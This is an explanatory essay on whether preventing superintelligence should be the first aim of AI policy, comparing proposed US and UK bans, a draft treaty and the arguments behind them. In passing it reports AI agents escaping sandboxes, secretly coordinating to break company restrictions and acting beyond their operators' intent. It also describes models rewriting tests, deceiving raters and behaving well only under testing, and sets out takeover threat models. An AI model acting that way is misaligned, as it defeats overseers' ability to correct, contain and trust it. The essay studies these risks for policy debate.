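# Should preventing superintelligence be the first aim of AI policy?

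## Superintelligence and the policy question it raises

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built one by December 2026, but several of the largest technology companies are trying to. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to make preventing superintelligence the first aim of AI policy, at least until someone can show that humans would stay in control. Others also worry about losing control but would rather focus on making AI safe or releasing it in small steps. Much of the disagreement stems from how companies build AI today.

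### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameters, then feed the network an enormous body of text and code and have it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how a tiny change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts all of them slightly in that direction. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. It mainly requires data and compute, the computing power used, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Many proposals for controlling AI start with compute because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which makes it easier for outsiders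 to count than ideas.

After this stage, the model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further to shape its behaviour. Human raters, or other models applying written principles, score its answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers also set it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and reinforce whatever led to success.

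Developers can then turn the model into an AI agent by running it in a loop with access to tools. The agent receives a goal, proposes an action such as running a command or opening a page, gets the result, and proposes the next action until it finishes the job or gives up. For example, a chatbot asked about a faulty program gives advice, whereas an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again.

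No one in this process writes down the system's aims in a form that it must obey. People in this field use an AI's "aims" to mean the outcomes that its behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not it has feelings. With an older program such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, an engineer could open the code and find what counted as a good position. With a frontier model, engineers can inspect only the parameters, which researchers can so far interpret only in part. Good behaviour in training is also not enough to establish what a model aims for. If raters reward honest answers, a model that aims at honesty will score well, but so will a model that aims at pleasing raters, as long as the raters can spot a lie. The two models will behave differently only later, on questions where the raters cannot check the answers. Developers do run more tests, but a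 model capable of telling a test from real use could behave well only in the test.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. An AGI could take over an accountant's job one month and a junior lawyer's the next, learning each about as well as a competent person does.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes superintelligence as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and capable of revolutionary technological and economic advances across many sectors, much faster than we are used to. One example would be a system that designs better drugs than any pharmaceutical company, writes better software than any team of engineers and negotiates better than any diplomat. This definition includes effects on the world as well as skill, which seems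 right, since a system might beat every human at written examinations and still change little.

Generality is the part of the definition that people most often miss. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for decades, and nobody proposes to ban them. A chess program cannot draft a contract, find a flaw in a bank's software or plan how to get more computers. The arguments for preventing superintelligence concern systems that are better than people at almost everything, including the things people would do to stop them.

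The best models of late 2026 fall between these cases. Those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The same models still fail at a good share of the research tasks that a person would complete in an afternoon, so they are superhuman at some tasks but not superintelligent. Their makers mean to go further. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim towards superintelligence, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs later that year. Forecasts of when anyone might build superintelligence range from a few years to several decades.

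Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, including when nobody is watching. If a company tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, an aligned agent repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that anything passes. For superintelligence, Bostrom and colleagues want techniques that ensure it behaves as intended "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". Those limits matter because a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip a safe method that makes its system much slower or more expensive.

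Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its makers do not know about, so that switching off the original would not stop it. Much milder failures have already happened. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that agents had again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, despite security upgrades that OpenAI made after an earlier attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could still stop the training, so this failure of containment fell well short of loss of control. But it shows that a leading company can wrongly believe it has fixed such a problem.

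Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. A model might find a more efficient training method, and the successor trained with that method might find a better one still. Bostrom and colleagues think that early superintelligent machines may quickly build more advanced versions, "plausibly" ending in an intelligence explosion. They trace this idea to a 1965 work by I. J. Good. People usually make technology safe by noticing faults and correcting them in the next version. If the process ran fast, they would have little time to do this.

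### How the US government renamed AI

Readers of American sources may now mistake references to AI in general for references to superintelligence, because the US government has renamed AI "Super Intelligence". President Trump ordered the change in Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which he signed on 29 September 2026, the same day leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old terms.

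Trump had pitched the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The name he wants to retire dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. In the order, Trump justified the change by pointing to improving capabilities, writing that these systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

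Legally, the new term is much more modest. For now it uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and film recommendation software plausibly meet that definition. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact.

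Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), warns lawyers and compliance staff that they will have to manage two vocabularies for the same systems. The debate about superintelligence has nearly the opposite problem, because one name now refers to two very different things. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They meant one type of highly advanced AI, but in the new official sense the same headline would announce a ban on AI in general, including spam filters. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that days after the order Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name doesn't show whether the force deals with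 superintelligence or AI in general. Spelling doesn't reliably separate the two meanings either, since the order uses two words but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) gives the new name as one. Those who argue for and against prevention still use "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense, though legislators who want to ban it need a more exact definition.

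### The aims that compete for first place

Calling preventing superintelligence the first aim of AI policy ranks it above other aims that people hold for good reasons. These include avoiding loss of control, preventing misuse, avoiding a concentration of power, protecting jobs and rights, securing national advantage, and bringing the benefits of AI sooner.

The case for avoiding loss of control rests on how much could be lost. Bostrom and colleagues consider it plausible that, once superintelligence arrives, the risk of AI-induced destruction, up to human extinction, would not be very small. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. They also raise the issue of fairness, since a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share this risk without having agreed to it. They conclude that she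 is owed a share of the benefits. Someone who favours prevention might reply that she should have a say in whether the risk is taken at all.

Solving alignment would not prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a criminal. Bostrom and colleagues worry about an extreme form of misuse, in which superintelligence could be used to discover a cheap, easily built weapon capable of destroying humanity. Governments are already dealing with more ordinary forms. A June 2026 order, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of federal and military systems.

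Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways power could concentrate even if the technology worked exactly as intended. Machines that could substitute for almost all human labour would threaten jobs and shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. Whoever builds the first superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody else can close. Automated policing and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or even of wider elites. That would also threaten rights, and Bostrom and colleagues would want individuals to keep some guaranteed control over their own lives.

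National advantage has had the clearest official backing in Washington. A January 2025 order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). According to Wiley Rein, Kratsios made a related argument at the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

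The benefits of superintelligence could be very large, so delaying it has a downside. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that for 5% of the world's output to pay every person $40,000 a year, the world would have to be 50 to 75 times as rich as in 2017, or about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, that would take some two centuries. They expect advanced AI to shorten the wait considerably. They also think medicine might free people from ageing not long after superintelligence arrives. For anyone who cares a great deal about their own survival or that of people now alive, a few decades' delay could therefore decide whether superintelligence is worth having.

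These aims conflict. A country or company determined to be first has reason to spend less on safety research, resist delays for testing, and avoid methods of control that slow its systems down. But measures to curb a race can also concentrate power and threaten rights. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might need intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a single authority at the top of the world order if global coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically. Many people who fear losing control of AI would fear such an authority nearly as much.

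Bostrom and colleagues designed their method to avoid saying which aim should take priority. They suppose that a person now gives some aim a weight *X*, and ask what weight *f*(*X*) the same person should give it if superintelligence is on the way. Someone who cares about safety should then care more, whether they now care a little or a lot. The method shows which way each person's priorities should shift, but not how a government should choose between safety and speed when it has given both more weight and cannot have both.

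Those who would put prevention first want governments to make it their primary objective that nobody builds a superintelligence humans cannot control. That objective would take priority over any other aim it conflicted with. Whether governments should adopt it depends partly on what else they could do about the same danger, and the proposals fall into three families. Prevention means policy aimed at ensuring that no one builds superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Safety by default means designs and rules under which a system is safe unless someone makes it unsafe, with developers showing that it is safe before they build or release it. Gradual deployment means releasing AI in steps, learning from each one, and tightening the safeguards as capabilities grow.

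## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

A law to prevent superintelligence has to specify which systems it forbids. Four recent texts try to do this: a public statement, a bill in the US Congress, a bill in the UK Parliament and a draft treaty. They share an aim but define superintelligence so differently that a company could break one while complying with another.

### The four texts

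The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched in October 2025. The first signatories, listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with five Nobel laureates, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They want a prohibition to stay in force until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement is a single sentence that doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how, which is partly why people who agree on little else could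 sign it.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued on 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright and to pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules for it. They introduced the bill itself on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell such systems would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

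*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who share the sponsors' worries also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two lawmakers but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

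On 8 September, the UK Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The May 2026 version of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. Individuals could get up to life in prison, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill would also restrict what it calls precursors, meaning resources, skills and research goals that bring superintelligence closer.

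*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, but it had not dismissed the danger. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), that AI agents had recently taken consequential actions their operators never intended. But Narayan also wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with such a ban. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still open to narrower measures on national security risks.

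Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. The bill never had much chance of passing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

The fourth text, a draft treaty, would bind states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book. MIRI offers the draft as an illustration, admits it has no expertise in international law, and describes the numerical limits as guesses. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to authorise and monitor AI training.

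| Text | What counts as superintelligence | When the ban would end | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks" | When both conditions hold | Hardin |
| US bill, summary of 3 September | A system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" them; also systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Never | Sanders and Casar |
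| US bill, as introduced on 23 September (paraphrase) | A system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Never | Stan |
| UK bill | An AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | No end date | ControlAI |
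| Draft treaty | AI whose "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" would let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | No end date | If Anyone Builds It |

### Permanent bans, conditional prohibitions, pauses and pacing

These proposals would stop different things for different lengths of time, though people often call them all bans. The US bill would ban superintelligence permanently. The Statement calls for a prohibition that would lift once stated conditions are met. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

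Any later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, so in practice it differs from a conditional one in what a developer would gain by solving the safety problem. A convincing solution would go a long way towards ending a conditional ban, but it would not change a permanent one until legislators acted. The Statement's conditions are vague, though. It does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether strong public support means a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a favourable opinion poll.

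A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. The one in the US bill would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because these conditions are administrative, a president could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and issuing weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving the posts empty.

Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed one form of pacing, a compulsory wait before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. A company under such a rule could still build superintelligence, only later. Pacing therefore prevents superintelligence only if someone has the power to extend the wait indefinitely.

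### What sets off the prohibition

A legal trigger is a fact that makes a rule apply to someone, such as a driver's blood alcohol level in many countries. A ban on superintelligence could use a capability trigger (what the system can do), a consequence trigger (what it could cause) or an input trigger (how much went into making it, usually measured as compute).

The Statement relies on capability alone. Testers can measure capability one task at a time, by giving a model legal problems or programming jobs and comparing its results with people's, but the outcome depends on which people they choose. FLI's definition requires a system to outperform "all humans", whereas Sanders and Casar write of "human cognitive performance" and do not specify whose. A model might beat the average adult at tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese but lose to a specialist in each. Such a model might already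 count as superintelligent if compared with the average adult, but would fall well short if compared with specialists.

Sobel's bill and the MIRI draft define superintelligence by the consequences it could have, as does the part of the US definition about disempowering humanity. This kind of definition comes closest to what people fear, and it would not prohibit a brilliant system that could not hurt anyone. But nobody can safely test whether an existing system meets it. Letting a system try to overthrow a government would be the most direct test, but a positive result would come too late. Testers could use a simulated network instead. If the system failed there, they would learn little, because it might do better with real money and human accomplices, or might have recognised the simulation and held back. If it succeeded, a system able to defeat a state would already be running. In most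 cases, regulators would therefore have to predict what a system could do before anyone built it, when they have the least evidence.

A model's consequences also depend on the rest of the world. If the British police and armed forces improved their cyber defences, an unchanged model could stop being superintelligent under Sobel's bill. The bill's definition also doesn't mention intelligence. A computer worm that adapted its behaviour in unforeseen ways, evaded the police and crippled the electricity grid could plausibly meet it, even though nobody would call a worm superintelligent.

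Compute is the easiest trigger to check, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. It is also the least closely related to danger. A weather forecasting model could pass 10²⁵ operations without being dangerous. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose that this amount halves every year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, so a developer could reach it while staying far below a limit of 10²⁵. A limit on training compute also doesn't cover gains made after training, when a company can get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once.

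MIRI's draft defines superintelligence by its power to destroy humanity, but it also sets limits on training compute. Any unauthorised training above those limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors would have to establish only the size of the training run and that it lacked permission. The agency could exempt harmless large projects, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. To deal with systems that need less compute, the draft restricts research into better training methods and lets the agency revise the limits. The main limit is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the US figure, so the agency would have to rely heavily on exemptions.

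### Four test cases

A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but does nothing except print its proofs would fall outside the Statement, because mathematics does not amount to most cognitive tasks. It seems to fall outside the US definition for similar reasons, and printing proofs would not by itself neutralise the British army. But the US pause would stop the project if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and at 10²⁴ the MIRI draft would presume that its makers were pursuing superintelligence. They could ask for an exemption, which requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's executive council. Sobel's bill would apply if the owners used the system for AI research and let it choose the methods, with no person approving each major stage. The bill treats that as automated AI research and development, and punishes it as severely as building superintelligence.

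Today's best general models are harder to classify. On 3 September, the day the US summary came out, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, Astra roughly matched humans at most cognitive tasks and arguably met the summary's "match or exceed" test. The later requirement that a system beat humans in most domains is narrower. It probably excludes today's models if the comparison is with skilled people, since the models still fail at many research tasks. Whether it excludes them is much less clear if the comparison is with an average adult.

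The US bill could cover today's models in another way. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reported that these include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so on a literal reading the deception criterion alone would cover almost every model on the market. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban.

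The sponsors invited the reading that their ban would cover some existing AI systems. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists subverting shutdown commands among the abilities to ban and justifies the bill by citing recent cases of AI agents escaping their makers' control. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The summary also has the new agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair a model and keep it. And Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much milder than banning it. A bill that carries 20-year sentences should make clear which systems it covers, and the sponsors could largely do so by stating how strong each trait must be before the ban applies.

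Sobel's bill creates more legal risk for developers of new models than for users of existing ones. One of its precursor skills is breaking into computer systems without human direction. When a developer's work materially improves such a skill, the court must presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to do so. Narayan told Parliament that, since late 2024, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably finish had doubled every five months. At that rate, nearly every new frontier model would trigger the presumption. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped. But they would not have to show recklessness if the developer set out to improve the skill, and that might include a security firm building an AI to find holes in its customers' networks.

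The MIRI draft would let people keep using today's models, as long as the models could not destroy humanity, but would forbid large amounts of further training on them. The Statement would not apply to today's models, because they don't yet outperform all humans at most tasks.

If many agents work together and none is superintelligent alone, it is unclear whether a ban would treat them as one system. A company might run a million copies of a model that divide up work and check each other's results. Together they might outperform any human organisation, even if no single copy outperforms a good engineer. Sanders's office described a much weaker example, in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A regulator who tested one agent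 at a time could easily have missed the danger.

A consequence trigger handles this case best, because it covers any system that could defeat a state, however many parts the system has. ControlAI's definition of an AI system, which covers anything that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, looks broad enough to include a swarm. A training limit works worst, because the company need not train anything new. MIRI's research restrictions may also miss this case. They cover methods of creating frontier models, but the draft excludes any method that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting (giving a model written instructions). Someone who found a better way to organise existing agents might therefore stay within the rules, and the agency would have to rely on its monitoring of chips.

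The last case is a model whose dangerous abilities are held back only by removable safeguards. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, or add filters, but the underlying ability remains. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters can often undo the refusals cheaply. The US summary covers this case directly with the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which is one of the better-drafted phrases in the four texts. A court would still need to know whether "easily" means an afternoon's work for one engineer or a month's work for a large company.

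ControlAI's proposal has a similar effect through its test for recklessness. A court would weigh a developer's extra precautions, but not those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence once it is built, so a developer could not defend building one by citing such safeguards. Under FLI's wording, a model that refuses to do something is presumably still "capable" of it. The compute limits in the MIRI draft apply regardless of a model's safeguards.

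### Whether the law can define superintelligence

The hard cases support a more general objection that nobody can write a workable definition of superintelligence, so a ban would forbid either a lot of useful AI or nothing. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes Sanders as wanting superintelligence to be as radioactive as enriched uranium. Inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and by convention they call uranium highly enriched from 20% upwards, but no instrument gives a percentage for superintelligence. Since the bills threaten people with decades in prison, it is only fair that engineers can know before starting a project whether it is a crime.

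Supporters of a ban can reply that laws often apply well before a dangerous product exists. States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI's annotations mention among the precedents, restrict the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves, with narrow exemptions. Sobel's bill applies the same idea to AI. Large providers of compute would have to keep a register of who uses it, how much and, as far as they know, for what. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the precursor skills. If regulators can restrict the steps toward superintelligence, they don't need to know exactly where it begins, just as they can set a speed limit without knowing the speed at which a particular driver would crash.

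They can also put the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, though the developer may argue otherwise. The charters in the US bill could work similarly. ControlAI goes further by building presumptions into criminal law. An individual charged under its bill could escape conviction by showing that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

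This reply seems largely right, but the precursor skills in Sobel's bill are much vaguer than chemical precursors, which a chemist can identify in a laboratory and a treaty can list by name. The skills also include a good part of what makes AI useful. A model that can break into a network can help defenders find the weak points first, and a model that can raise money without help can run a business. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't remove the need for a definition, because the developer has to know what to disprove. ControlAI's proposal addresses part of this difficulty by requiring the government to publish the threat that each precaution addresses and its reasons for thinking that the precautions go no further than necessary. Ministers would have to review that assessment at least every six months.

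The most workable law would probably use compute to decide which projects need permission and tests of particular abilities to decide which of them get it. The law could define superintelligence by its consequences to state its purpose, but it wouldn't need that definition to decide individual cases. In practice this would be a licensing system for advanced AI in general, under which regulators would refuse anything that came too close to superintelligence. It would first affect companies training ordinary frontier models, years before anyone could show that superintelligence was close.

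## The argument that prevention should come first

Even if the law can define superintelligence well enough to forbid it, governments need a reason to rank that ban above everything else they want from AI. Campaigners word the case differently, but in full it has five premises:

1. Someone could build superintelligence within years.
2. Nobody knows how to keep it under control.
3. Losing control of it would be irreversible and would destroy what every other policy protects.
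4. Governments can prevent it at an acceptable cost.
5. No weaker policy would lower the risk enough.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If superintelligence were a century away, governments could deal with more urgent problems first. If engineers had a reliable method of control, a law could require them to use it. If people could recover from losing control, they could find the fault and try again, as they do after a plane crash. If prevention were impossible or ruinous, it would make a poor first aim however great the danger. And if compulsory testing reduced the risk nearly as much as a ban would, few people would want to accept the burdens of a ban.

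None of the premises has to be certain, though. The first three together give the risk of doing nothing. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the next 20 years, a 40% chance that its makers then lose control, and a 50% chance that this ends in catastrophe. That person thinks control would probably hold, but still sees a 10% risk of catastrophe. The last two premises concern how much of that risk each policy would remove and what drawbacks it would have.

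The third premise is the main reason for ranking one aim above the others, and we can test it without first deciding how soon superintelligence might come.

### Who accepts which premises

MIRI's *The Problem* states all five premises in a strong form. MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They think the field is nowhere near able to give such a system good aims that last, and they put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want nobody to build superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that it would not destroy us. They think oversight by the US and a few allies would not be enough, because a superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it. They say least about the downsides of a worldwide ban, which they admit is "a large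 ask", and argue mostly that the alternative is worse.

MIRI's most urgent request is a smaller one, that governments build an "off switch". This would mean tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. Governments that doubt the extinction argument might still want an off switch for lesser emergencies.

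Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case for putting prevention first to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Campaigners at ControlAI reach a similar conclusion. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), its founder, Andrea Miotti, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher associated with ControlAI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most important thing was to "fully arrest" the development of superintelligence. Leahy called this the first step, to be followed by sensible regulation of technologies with both good and bad uses (transcript, openparliament.ca).

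Many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence accept much less. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Bengio as wanting new AI systems to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a condition that a safe superintelligence could meet. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, whom Hardin quotes, wants people to develop powerful AI tools rapidly and considers superintelligence "completely unnecessary". For anyone who agrees with Moore, preventing superintelligence means giving up very little. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the Statement to mean roughly that, under present conditions, nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He thought it valuable to make that common knowledge, even without asking for a particular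 policy.

Hinton and Bengio also signed an earlier statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could fully agree with that statement and still deny that AI should come first.

### What "first" could mean

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million and cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. About 8 billion people are alive, and a millionth of that is 8,000, so the measure would prevent 8,000 expected deaths at a cost of more than a billion dollars each. Whether a government that puts prevention first should fund this measure depends on what the government means by "first".

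Under strict priority, which philosophers call lexical, no amount of any other good can outweigh the first aim. The government would have to pay the $10 trillion, then look for the next one-in-a-million reduction in risk and pay for that. Schools and hospitals would get money only when spending it elsewhere could not lower the risk further. Strict priority is stranger still if the aim is specifically to prevent superintelligence, because a government would have to accept a much higher risk of nuclear war to remove a tiny risk from AI.

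A side constraint limits what a government may do, whatever its goals. A ban on torture, for instance, binds the police however many crimes torture might solve, but does not oblige them to spend their whole budget preventing torture elsewhere. A government under a similar constraint against superintelligence would refuse to build or license it, but could still turn down the $10 trillion measure. However, training almost any new model carries some minute risk of catastrophe, so the constraint needs a risk threshold, and the government still has to weigh risks against benefits to choose one.

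If a government gives deaths from extinction a heavy but finite weight, the answer depends on how much the measure reduces the risk and what it costs. US agencies typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so preventing 8,000 expected deaths is worth roughly $100 billion. Even a government that gave deaths from extinction ten times the usual weight would reject the measure, though it might well accept one that cut the risk by a thousandth at the same price.

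Finally, "first" can mean earliest. In *Aligned to whom?*, from the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to settle whether to rush ahead with superintelligence before debating what to do with it if someone could build it safely. They think debating the second question makes superintelligence look like a prize and so encourages countries to race for it. They also warn that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity". A government that followed this advice would consider the $10 trillion measure early, and could then reject it. Dealing with something earlier doesn't imply that it matters more, just as a surgeon stops a patient's bleeding before treating their cancer, even if the cancer is more likely to kill them.

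Putting the prevention of superintelligence strictly ahead of every other aim of AI policy seems indefensible, but giving it a heavy, finite weight is much easier to defend, especially if governments also make early decisions about anything they could not reverse.

### Whether losing control would be final

MIRI's researchers argue that a superintelligence would have reasons to remove humanity. They expect it to pursue some long-term goal, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off or change its goal. More resources would also help, and humans depend on many of the same ones. Humans might also build a rival, which would give the system another reason to remove us. MIRI imagines the system as at least comparable to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and so fit about 200 years of thought into a week. Physical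 experiments would slow the system down, but MIRI still expects it to win any conflict with humans, and to hide its intentions until it could.

Some optimists appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking over.

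The weaker part of the argument is the step from what a superintelligence could want to what it would want. MIRI reasons that most possible goals would be very bad for us. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise a similar inference about how future societies will use resources. They note that almost all ways of arranging matter fail to produce a working car, yet General Motors reliably produces cars because it is trying to. AI developers are also trying to give their systems good goals. So the number of bad goals shows little by itself, and the argument depends on how well developers can do this, which is the subject of the second premise.

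Losing control also might not kill everyone. MacAskill and Assadi mention an AI that disempowers humanity but conserves our species, as we have conserved giant pandas. Courts, hospitals and elections might continue, but only for as long as the AI allowed. The third premise therefore holds in a slightly weaker form. Losing control of a superintelligence could cause extinction, and would at least leave people unable to protect anything else they value. That is still an excellent reason to avoid losing control, but it applies only to superintelligence. If today's agents escaped onto a few hidden servers, engineers could probably find and remove them as they would a computer worm.

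### The value of avoiding extinction

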